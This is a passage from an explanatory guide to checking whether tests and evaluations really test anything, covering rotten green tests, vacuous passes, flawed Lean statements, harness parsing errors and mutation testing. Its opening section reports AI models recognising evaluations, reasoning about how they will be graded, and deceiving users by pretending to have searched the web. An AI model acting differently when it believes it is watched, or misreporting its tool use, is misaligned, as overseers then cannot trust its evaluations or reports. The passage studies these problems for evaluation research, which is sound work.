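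A bad result is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated, because Mythos 5 described a real person the same way. They also cite an OpenAI figure that models made such remarks 0.76% of the time during real work inside the company.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can intervene more directly. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing the internal pattern associated with evaluation changed safety-related behaviour. These studies are the best evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour, although such interventions may also alter other things in the model. Outside evaluators rarely have the access needed to repeat them.

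### Build scenarios from real use

Instead of removing cues from an artificial scenario one at a time, evaluators can start from a real session. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed such use, removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The model under test then wrote the next reply. They compared these simulated conversations with real ones and with traditional evaluations, using GPT-5.2 throughout:

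| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

On all three measures, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

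Even real tasks can look like tests if the software around them looks artificial. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers ran tasks from AISI's everyday use of a coding assistant through the same simulation software as their test scenarios. If a judge then mistakes the real tasks for tests, the simulator must be making them look artificial. The cues can even reveal who is running the test. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted software, had identified the institute by name despite precautions.

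Connecting the agent to real services would remove many of these cues, but the July incident shows that this is dangerous. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the responses of an agent's tools. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### Ask a judge to pick the real transcript

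Williams and colleagues measured how realistic the imitation was by showing a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same coding session and asking which was real. The judge would pick a perfect imitation half the time. The judge picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of the extra material, and in 49.5% when it had all of it.

A different judge might still be able to tell the difference. This one was a language model, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the simulator may have suited that judge's blind spots. A person can do the same comparison, but it is slow because an agent's session may contain hundreds of tool calls.

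The judge may also react to something other than realism. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes two precautions. The researchers continued real sessions artificially and compared the results with 30 other real sessions, ten of which were chosen to contain misbehaviour so that the judge couldn't just pick the better-behaved transcript as the real one. Since some real sessions look odd, they also measured how often the judge accepted the original sessions as real, and checked if it accepted the artificial continuations less often.

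### Compare the results with behaviour after release

Grading the model's behaviour in real use with the same grader as in the test is the equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road. Williams and colleagues did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

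For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the predicted and actual rates correlated closely (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Where a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also cover, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

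But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also badly underestimated one behaviour, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which a judge of transcripts might not notice.

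Outside evaluators usually have no access to a company's logs. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Such data could still support a rough comparison of two models, since 64% of the time it correctly predicted which one would misbehave less.

Comparison with real use comes too late to prevent the first failures, so it works best if a company releases a model to a small group first. It also depends on the grader, and some kinds of deception are hard to detect unless they show up in the model's written reasoning. The simulation, like any random sample, can easily miss rare failures.

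## Confirm that the harness ran and checked something

Even with a realistic order and the right expected fee, a test can pass a faulty program if it never compares the program's output with that fee. A harness commonly records a pass when a test reports no failure, as *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) points out, so a test that checks nothing can pass.

### How a test passes without checking anything

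Both of these tests pass on the shop's faulty function:

```
def test_large_orders_ship_free():
    totals = load_totals("orders.csv")
    large = [t for t in totals if t >= 5000]  # 50 euros in cents
    for total in large:
        assert shipping_fee(total) == 0

def test_order_of_50_ships_free():
    try:
        assert shipping_fee(50) == 0
    except Exception:
        print("Could not check the fee")
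```

The file stores totals in euros, but whoever wrote the first test thought it stored them in cents. No order exceeds 200 euros, so `large` is empty and the loop never runs. In the second test, the order and the expected fee are right, and the assertion fails. But Python signals a failed assertion by raising an exception, and the `except` line catches it before it reaches pytest. Both tests would pass even if the function crashed on every call.

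There are many other ways to get the same result:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The harness doesn't find the tests | Someone renames `test_fees.py` to `fee_checks.py`, and pytest no longer recognises it as a test file |
| The harness skips the tests | They need a database password that the build server doesn't have |
| The test ends before its assertion | It returns early if the currency service doesn't respond |
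| Nobody waits for an asynchronous check | In Python, calling an asynchronous `check_invoice(order)` without `await` doesn't run it |
| The test compares a value with itself | A function changes an order and returns the same object, and the test compares that object with the "original" |
| A missing result counts as a success | The grader crashes, and the release script finds no failures in an empty file |

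Pytest returns an error code if it finds no tests at all, but it can't detect that one of 20 files is missing. It also reports success if it skips every test it finds.

### Rotten green tests

Programmers call a passing test "green". In *Rotten Green Tests*, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2018) coined the term "rotten green test" for a test that contains assertions but passes without running them. They studied software written in the programming language Pharo. One test was supposed to check that a function writes out a list with commas between the items. The programmer who wrote it misunderstood how to read the text back, so the test split an empty string, had no parts to loop over, and never ran its assertions. Someone reported the problem in February 2013, but the project closed the report without a change, and the test was still there at the end of 2017. A coverage report would not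 have revealed the problem, because the test does run the function.

The researchers' tool, DrTest, finds these tests in two steps. It first analyzes the code to find which tests contain an assertion, either directly or in a helper function. It then runs each test with modified assertion functions that record each call. A passing test that contains an assertion but never runs one is rotten. Tests with no assertions are classed separately as smoke tests, since their writers may only have wanted to check that the program runs without an error.

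DrTest flagged 34 of the 14,539 tests in eight parts of Pharo. Fifteen of them tested the compiler. In ten of these, a comment said the test should stop if the program's source code was unavailable, but the condition was reversed, so the test stopped whenever the code was available. The other five were meant to check how Pharo rewrites certain instructions while a program runs, but a bug in that rewriting inserted an early return into the tests, which stopped them from detecting the bug. Many of the remaining 19 were deliberate, such as tests that apply only to some kinds of collection.

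This first version of DrTest flagged a test only if none of its assertions ran, so one trivial assertion at the top would have hidden others that never ran. The method in the 2019 conference paper, also called *Rotten Green Tests*, tracks each assertion separately. The paper reports 294 rotten tests among 19,905 in mature Pharo projects, or about 1.5%.

Researchers have since found rotten tests in more widely used languages. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) examined 67 popular Java projects and found 427 rotten tests in 26 of them. In 253 of the tests, the assertion was inside a condition. One test in Alibaba's Sentinel project looped over a list that was always empty, like the shop's first test. The total is somewhat too high because it includes 16 tests that used `assertTrue(false)` to force a failure instead of the clearer `fail()`. The tool counted these without checking whether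 the line ran.

*Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* describes a detector built into the test framework, so developers don't have to change their tests or run a separate tool. The detector found 183 rotten assertions in the tests of LLVM, a collection of compiler software, and one in Google Test's own suite. It can raise false alarms when one test runs with several settings and some assertions apply only to some of them, and it doesn't detect rotten assertions in helper functions.

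A rotten test does harm only if the code it was meant to check is wrong. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) examined about 100 mature projects in each language and found rotten tests in all three. In Pharo and Python, it also found real bugs in code that rotten tests were meant to check.

### Statements that are true because nothing meets the condition

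The shop's first test checks that every large order ships free. Only a large order that does not ship free can make this statement false. If the file has no large orders, the statement is true, and so is any other statement about every large order, such as "every large order costs 500 euros to ship". Logicians call a statement about every member of an empty set vacuously true.

The same problem arises in model checking, in which a program examines every state that a design, such as a computer chip, can reach. Suppose a chip must satisfy "every request eventually gets a response". A chip that can never send a request passes vacuously. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM published an efficient way to detect vacuous passes. They reported that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the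 design, the property or the model of the chip's surroundings.

The basic method is to replace part of the property and run the checker again. For example, an engineer could change the property to "after every request, something impossible happens". If the chip still passes, it never sends a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now look for vacuous passes as a standard step. However, *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. For instance, a property might pass vacuously because it concerns a feature that the chip's designers deliberately switched off.

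A tester can do the same with an ordinary test by changing the expected answer to an impossible one. If the shop's team changes the expected fee from 0 to −1, both of the tests above still pass, which shows that neither can fail. *Bounded Loops* reports that no automatic equivalent exists for the test suites that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. Detectors for rotten tests find some tests that cannot fail, but they would miss the shop's second test, because its assertion runs and only the failure goes unreported.

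### Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematicians and AI systems increasingly write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. For example, if the theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the theorem is vacuous.

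In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such defects in five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, many of them about possible defects that a person would have to confirm. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample or a contradiction in the hypotheses. These counts include the same problem more than once if it appears in several versions.

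One problem required N to be the smallest number with a certain periodic property, but the formal definition gave every number that property. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could solve the problem without doing the mathematics. Another formal statement was merely too weak. The original problem was to prove an inequality and find when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version included only the inequality.

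In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug allowed the `apply?` command to report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this problem in at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, test for contradictory hypotheses by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether Lean still accepts the proof. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion. They added this test after a language model judged a formal statement faithful to its source, although two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other.

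They combined the placeholder test with numerical checks and reviews by language models, and tried the combination on 471 statements about mathematical functions. It accepted 105 statements, of which 5 were wrong, while GPT-5.5 on its own accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong. But the combination also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5. These figures are for all the checks together, so they don't show how much the placeholder test contributed.

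The placeholder test can't detect a statement that is consistent but too weak. In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 from a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. The weakness was in the written problem, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have kept it. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for an expert to confirm that the formal statement was right.

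Some evaluations now include that kind of review. For a set of 68 open conjectures, Epoch AI took 50 formal statements from a public library and had software write the rest. An expert then compared the software's statements with the original problems. Epoch AI accepts a solution only if a separate proof checker called Comparator approves it. *AI4SLT* (2026) recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. In that project, an AI missed three wrong statements over several rounds of review, and a person found them by constructing counterexamples.

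An AI can still help if its task is to break the formalization. For *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which proves part of a geometry conjecture, researchers had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove something stronger than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the published results they relied on. The problems included a published statement that was wrong and a formal statement that didn't match its source.

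### When the harness misreads the log

A test can run properly and still have no effect on the verdict if the harness records its result under the wrong name. Yu and colleagues, who found that some SWE-bench tasks had insufficient tests, also found this fault in the SWE-bench harness. The harness searches the tests' printed output for results, using a separate set of patterns for each project. One test in Django, a web framework, printed its name on one line and a description followed by "ok" on the next. The harness recorded the test's name as "Regression for #9362", which was part of the description. In another Django task, it failed to read the names of 55 tests.

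Yu and colleagues wrote a better parser, the part of the harness that reads the log, and used it to correct the lists of tests that a patch must pass. The lists changed for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the original benchmark. The corrections showed that the harness had wrongly passed only 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified and 64 on Lite. The 79 came from 45 agents, so on average the parsing errors raised an agent's score by less than half a percentage point. Still, they let through almost as many wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified as insufficient tests did.

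Many test programs can write their results to a structured file, such as pytest's XML report. Reading this file is safer than searching a printed log, but the harness should still compare the test names in it with the ones it expects.

### Routine checks for every run

A team can add a few checks that run after the tests and before anyone sees the verdict. In this example, `expected` is a set of test names that the team keeps with the code, and `results` matches each test's name with its status:

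```
expected = read_names("expected_tests.txt")
results = read_results("results.xml")

if results.pop("test_that_must_fail", None) != "failed":
    raise SystemExit("The harness missed a known failure")
if not expected or set(results) != expected:
    raise SystemExit("Tests are missing or unexpected")
if any(status != "passed" for status in results.values()):
    raise SystemExit("Some tests failed or did not run")
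```

The harness should delete the old results file before each run, or a crash could leave the previous run's passes in place. Comparing test names is better than comparing totals, because the total stays the same if one test is lost and another is added. When someone removes a test on purpose, they also have to remove its name from the list of expected tests, and a reviewer can see that change.

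The test that must fail could expect a fee of −1 on an order of 10 euros. If the harness reports it as passed, or doesn't report it at all, nobody should trust the other passes from that run. This catches a parser that misses failures or a harness that swallows every exception. A test that crashes and one that times out are also worth adding, since the harness may handle them differently from a failed assertion. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent is a deliberately wrong answer to a task, and later an agent that does nothing useful.

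None of this reveals a single rotten test among working ones, so the team also needs to count the assertions that run in each test. In Jest, a test framework for JavaScript, `expect.assertions(2)` makes a test fail unless exactly two assertions run. In the shop's first test, adding the line `assert len(large) > 0` before the loop would be enough. A minimum count for the whole suite is less useful, because a test that runs no assertions can go unnoticed when other tests run thousands.

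The harness should also accept a known correct answer. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a task that asked for a list of drugs in a standard chemical notation. The grading script searched the answer for the name "Foscarnet", so a correct answer in the requested notation would have failed. They found the mismatch by having language models compare the instructions, reference solution and grading script, and the benchmark's authors confirmed this and 11 other defects. Auditing 50 tasks from another benchmark this way cost less than $15.

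Finally, a test or task that nobody could evaluate needs its own status. *Rotten Green*, a catalogue entry on this kind of test, recommends marking unfinished tests as pending so that they show up in reports. It notes that every common test program has a marker for this. Pytest, for example, has `@pytest.mark.skip`. The team can list the tests it expects to skip, with a reason for each, and stop the release if any others are skipped.

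The status given to a missing result can change a benchmark score substantially. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and fails 20, and the grader crashes on the other 20. The score is 80% if missing results count as passes, 75% if the harness leaves those tasks out, and 60% if they count as failures. Reporting "60 passed, 20 failed, 20 not evaluated" lets readers see the whole range. The 75% figure assumes that the agent did equally well on the tasks where the grader crashed, which may be wrong because graders may crash more often on badly formed answers.

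## Plant faults and count how many the tests notice

Even if the harness runs every assertion and records every result correctly, the tests may miss most faults. A team can check by planting small faults in its program and counting how many make a test fail. Many teams measure coverage instead because it takes less effort, but coverage only measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether they would notice a fault in it.

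### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a program that runs during the tests. Statement coverage counts the statements that run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that occur, such as the true and false outcomes of an `if`. Neither measures whether the tests check the results.

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives a small example. An object stores a number that starts at 0. Its `add` method increases the number, and its `isEven` method reports whether the number is even. The only test adds 6 and checks that the number is even. The test runs every statement and branch, so coverage is 100%. But if a programmer deletes the contents of `add`, the number stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

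Low coverage is easier to interpret, since no test can detect a fault in a line that never runs. Whether high coverage predicts fault detection has been disputed since at least 2014, when Inozemtseva and Holmes published *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew suites at random from the tests of five Java systems, 31,000 suites in all according to *Silent Success* (2026), and counted how many planted faults each suite detected. Suites with higher coverage detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was only low to moderate, according to the paper's main conclusion as quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's 2021 review. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended using coverage to find under-tested code, but not as a target.

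*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, objected that developers seldom compare many suites for one program. They have one suite and want to know how good it is. Across suites from many real projects, statement coverage best predicted how many planted faults a suite detected. Another practical objection to holding the number of tests fixed is that developers usually raise coverage by adding tests.

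Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using 101,123 tests that language models had written for the 318 Java methods in their study of faulty code. This time the number of tests hardly mattered. They think this is because a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas the researchers in 2014 drew a set number of tests from a pool for the whole project.

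When the models wrote tests from correct code, the models whose tests reached higher branch coverage also detected more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. Among suites by the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. Coverage can therefore help a team choose a model for writing regression tests, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular suite would find a bug already in the code.

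The assertions seem to matter more. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites Zhang and Mesbah's study of Java programs, in which test effectiveness correlated strongly with the number of assertions and with assertion coverage. Assertion coverage is roughly the share of the code whose results the assertions check.

### Mutation testing step by step

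Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, measures inputs and assertions together. It works like this:

1. Choose the mutation operators, which are rules for making small changes. Google's system has five. They replace an arithmetic operator, a logical connector such as "and", or a comparison, insert an operator such as a minus sign, or delete a block of statements.
2. Run the tests on the unchanged program. They must all pass, because a test that already fails can't show whether a change made a difference.
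3. Apply one operator in one place to make a mutant, and repeat this for other places and operators.
4. Run the tests on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has noticed the mutant, or "killed" it in the usual jargon. Otherwise the mutant survives.
5. Remove the equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program.
6. Divide the number of mutants noticed by the number that remain. The result is the mutation score.

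Suppose the shop's team has corrected its fee function to use `>=` and now makes five mutants of it. The corrected function returns fees of 5, 0 and 0 for orders of 10, 50 and 100 euros. Test A checks that all three fees are non-negative, Test B checks that the fee is 5 for the order of 10 and 0 for the order of 100, and Test D checks that the fee is 0 for the order of 50.

| Change to the corrected function | Fees on 10, 50 and 100 | Test A | Test B | Test D |
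|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | 5, 5, 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 0, 5, 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `>=` becomes `==` | 5, 0, 5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The `if` block disappears | 5, 5, 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `return 5` becomes `return -5` | −5, 0, 0 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Test A has a mutation score of 20%, Test B 80% and Test D 60%. Tests A and B together score only 80%, because neither detects the mutant in the first row, which is the shop's original fault. That surviving mutant is more useful to the team than the score, because it shows that the suite needs a test with an order of 50.

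### Mutants that change nothing

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. *Lecture 2*, from a course on software engineering, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns *a* if *a* < *b*, and *b* otherwise. Changing `<` to `<=` affects only which number the function returns when the two are equal, so the result is the same. No test can fail on this mutant, so it shouldn't count as a miss.

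No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant. To see why, take any program and put it inside these two functions:

```
def original():
    program()
    return 0

def mutant():
    program()
    return 1
```

If `program` runs forever, neither function returns, so they are equivalent. If it stops, they return different numbers. A tool that could always recognise equivalent mutants could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Some cases can still be decided. For the shop's function, the team can run the original and the mutant on all 20,000 possible totals.

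For larger programs, people use approximations. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used a language model to plant faults, but 25% of the resulting mutants were trivially identical to the original code. They then gave a model both versions and asked whether the two would always do the same thing. Of the mutants it judged equivalent, 79% were, but it found only 47% of all the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%.

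Charoosaei and colleagues kept only the mutants that a model could expose. This guarantees that each remaining mutant is a real change, but it also discards real faults that the model missed, so the remaining ones are probably easier to expose than average.

A team without such tools can report a range. If the tests detect 80 of 100 mutants, the score is at least 80%, and it would be 100% if all 20 survivors were equivalent. If the team then reads ten survivors and finds that six are equivalent, that suggests about 12 of the 20 are equivalent and the score is roughly 80/88, or 91%.

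### Delete whole methods first

Ordinary mutation testing takes a lot of computing because a large program has many places to change. Extreme mutation testing takes less. It removes the whole body of one method at a time. If the method has to return a value, the tool makes two versions that each return a fixed value, such as 0 and 1 for a whole number. A method is "pseudo-tested" if the tests run it but none of them fails on any of these versions.

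The shop's fee function would be pseudo-tested if Test A were its only test, because 0 and 1 are both non-negative. Test B would fail on both versions. Extreme mutation testing therefore shows that Test A's check is too loose, but not that Test B leaves out an order of 50.

Niedermayr and colleagues applied the technique to 14 open-source Java projects. In projects with unit tests, which check a small piece of code, on average 11% of the methods the tests ran were pseudo-tested. In projects with system tests, which run the whole program and check the end result, the average was 35%, and in one project it was 71%. A system test can run thousands of methods and then check a single report, so its coverage figure is especially misleading.

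Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 projects and found that 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested. Every project had some, and the share ranged from 1% to 46%. One of these methods writes the same data to two places. Its test checked only that both places held the same data, so the test still passed when the method wrote nothing. Another test ran a method on several pairs of names but had no assertion. When the researchers added one, they discovered that the first pair of names was wrong.

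Ordinary mutants can hide this kind of gap, because a method may get a perfect mutation score only because it crashes easily. In the jsoup project, the tests detected all 69 mutants of a method called `load`, since every one made the program crash. But when the researchers removed the method's whole body, every test passed.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who considered only 30 worth further testing. In 11 of their 14 projects, Niedermayr and colleagues had rated more than half of the pseudo-tested methods as medium or high importance, but they relied mainly on the methods' names. The developers knew the code, so their judgment is probably the better guide to how much work a list of pseudo-tested methods will create.

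### How Google and Meta use planted faults

Google's developers submit about 60,000 code changes a day, too many for a full mutation analysis of each. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) describe a much smaller version, which makes at most one mutant for each changed line that the tests run. During code review, it shows the author and reviewers up to seven surviving mutants per file. Reviewers can ask for a test, and authors can mark a mutant as not useful. Google doesn't compute a mutation score, partly because developers would find it hard to act on.

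Petrović and colleagues analysed 14.7 million mutants in 662,584 code changes. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the less likely new mutants in that file were to survive. Projects that used only coverage reports showed no such effect. The projects that used mutation testing had chosen to do so, so some of the difference may come from the kind of team that signs up. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) gives slightly later totals of almost 17 million mutants, about 2 million of which Google had shown to developers.

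At Meta, Foster and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a description of an earlier privacy fault and asked it to write similar faults into other code. The existing tests missed 9,095 of the resulting mutants, and the model, when prompted again, classified 4,660 of these as real changes. It then wrote tests for them, 571 of which passed on the current code and failed on a mutant. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. Almost half of the 571 tests added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded those.

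*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses planted faults to look for bugs in a code change before it goes live. A model reads the proposed change, infers what the programmer is trying to do and lists ways it could go wrong. For each possible mistake, it plants the mistake in a copy of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the faulty copy. The system then runs the test on the proposed change. If the test fails, the change has altered the code's behaviour, either by mistake or on purpose.

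This produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes, about twice as many as when the system skipped the list of risks and treated the change as a mutant. Most of the failures were false alarms. After filtering them with fixed rules and language models, Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 failures over about six weeks. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in use. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so finding one real bug in five reports was worth their time. The study doesn't show how many bugs the system missed.

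### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Mutation testing assumes that tests able to detect simple faults will usually detect complicated ones too, which is called the coupling effect. In 2014, René Just and colleagues tested this assumption on 357 real faults in five open-source programs. As Just (2024) summarised in the keynote *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, test suites that detected more mutants also detected more real faults, and coverage did not explain the relationship. Zhao and colleagues cite a later study by Papadakis and colleagues, in which most of the correlation disappeared among suites of the same size.

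Petrović and colleagues studied 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had already fixed. For each bug, they looked for a mutant near the faulty code that passed the old tests but failed the test added with the fix. They found one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. A developer who had seen that mutant when the bug was new might have written a test that exposed the bug.

The researchers read 50 of the other bugs to see why no mutant matched. Stronger or additional operators might have helped with 27. For the remaining 23, they couldn't think of a suitable operator, for instance because the mistake was in a configuration or in the specification. They conclude that mutation testing can help check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

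All of these bugs were in code that people wrote. Hamidi and colleagues instead collected 6,066 hard faults from programs written by language models. Five models wrote 233,300 programs, some from deliberately vague task descriptions, and 73,785 of the programs were faulty. The researchers discarded 43,272 faults as too easy to find and kept only the hardest remaining one for each task and model. For each of these, they built 100 test suites by picking model-written tests at random and keeping those that raised the measure in question, until each suite scored as high as the whole collection of tests.

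| Measure used to build the suite | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

Suites built for a high mutation score did no better overall than those built for coverage, and for the same number of tests, none of the three measures was much better than picking tests at random. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that language models make different mistakes from people, and that planted faults don't resemble the models' mistakes. The evidence for this is thin because the study includes no human faults chosen in the same way. Any suite would do poorly on a set made up only of faults that most tests don't trigger.

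The gap between the two columns comes from the assertions. The models wrote the tests with the faulty code in view, and tests written this way often copy the code's behaviour. The study credits a suite with catching a mutant whenever the mutant's output differs from the original program's, even if no assertion rejects it. A high score therefore shows that the suite has good inputs, but not that its expected answers are correct.

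Hamidi and colleagues then tried to repair the assertions. They kept the inputs that exposed a fault and had a model work out the expected answers from the task description, without seeing the code. For suites built for mutation score, this raised the share of faults detected by 6.6 percentage points on average. The best result was for faults produced by GPT-5-mini in one collection of tasks, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. The original suites had triggered 77% of those faults, so most of the new expected answers must have been wrong or too weak.

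Suites built for coverage didn't improve. The researchers attribute this to having changed only the assertions and not the inputs, but that was also true of the suites that did improve. Since the coverage suites had triggered at least as many faults, better assertions should have helped them too. Until someone explains this, the 6.6 points are an uncertain estimate of the gain from better expected answers.

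### How a wrong test can raise the score

The calculation for the shop began with the corrected function. A team that doesn't know about the fault will make its mutants from the faulty one, which returns fees of 5, 5 and 0. Test C, whose author copied the expected fee of 5 on an order of 50 from the program, now passes. The same kinds of change give these results:

| Change to the faulty function | Fees on 10, 50 and 100 | Test A | Test B | Test C |
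|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | 5, 0, 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| `>` becomes `<` | 0, 5, 5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `>` becomes `==` | 5, 0, 5 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The `if` block disappears | 5, 5, 5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `return 5` becomes `return -5` | −5, −5, 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The mutant in the first row is the correct program. Tests A and B both pass on it, so together they score 80%. Test C fails on it, so adding that test raises the score to 100%. The team now has full coverage and a perfect mutation score, but the shop still overcharges every customer who spends exactly 50 euros.

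Only a test that enforces the fault can detect that mutant and add the last 20 points to the score. Test D expects the right fee, so it fails on the unchanged program and can't be used, because step 2 requires every test to pass. Zhao and colleagues left mutation scores out of their experiments on faulty code because this requirement excludes the tests that reveal the bug.

The corrected function with Tests A, B and D also scores 100%, and the individual tests score 20%, 80% and 60% in both cases. Nobody could tell from these numbers which function the shop is using.

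A snapshot test of all 20,000 fees would also get a perfect score, even if the stored fees are wrong, because every non-equivalent mutant changes at least one fee.

A tool that writes tests for surviving mutants is likely to make this mistake because it has to treat the current code as correct. In their instructions to the model, Foster and colleagues called the current code the "original correct class" and asked for tests that pass on it and fail on the mutant. Given the shop's faulty function and the mutant in the first row, a model can follow such instructions only by writing a test like Test C. Engineers at Meta reviewed the tests, but a reviewer who sees a passing test for a "bug" may not think to ask which version is faulty. Becker and colleagues' system can catch a new fault because it takes its expected behaviour from the version before the change, but it will still accept any fault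 already in that version.

The team can avoid the trap by checking the requirements whenever a mutant survives. The tool would report that no test distinguishes `>` from `>=`. Before writing a test, someone finds an input on which the two differ, an order of 50, and looks up the fee in the shop's rule. Under that rule, the order ships free, so the mutant is right and the program is wrong. The bugs at Google suggest that surviving mutants could often prompt such a check, but Petrović and colleagues didn't measure how often developers would look up the answer instead of copying it from the program.

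It also helps to calculate the score again using only tests whose expected answers come from outside the code. In the shop, that would exclude Test C and bring the score back down to 80%.

### What a high or low score shows

A high mutation score shows that the tests are sensitive to small changes in the code. If the code is correct now, the tests will probably fail when someone later makes the kind of mistake that the mutation operators imitate. The share of non-equivalent mutants that survive can then serve as an estimate of how often faulty programs pass.

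That estimate will be too low if the tests miss faults of other kinds, such as the 30% of Google's bugs that matched no mutant. It can't be used if the expected answers came from a faulty program, because a correct version would fail the tests.

A low score shows that the tests overlook many changes, but it isn't evidence that the program is faulty. For example, developers' tests for ten agent systems caught only about a third of the planted faults. This showed that the tests could miss many faults, but it didn't show how many real ones they had missed. The surviving mutants show which changes the tests overlook, though some will be equivalent to the original program or too trivial to deserve a test. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) adds that a mutant may survive one set of checks and fail another that the experiment didn't include.

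A team should therefore be careful about using the score to rank tests or decide which to keep. On the corrected function, Test B scores 80% and Test D only 60%, but Test D is the one that would have revealed the shop's fault.

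## Run entries that ought to fail

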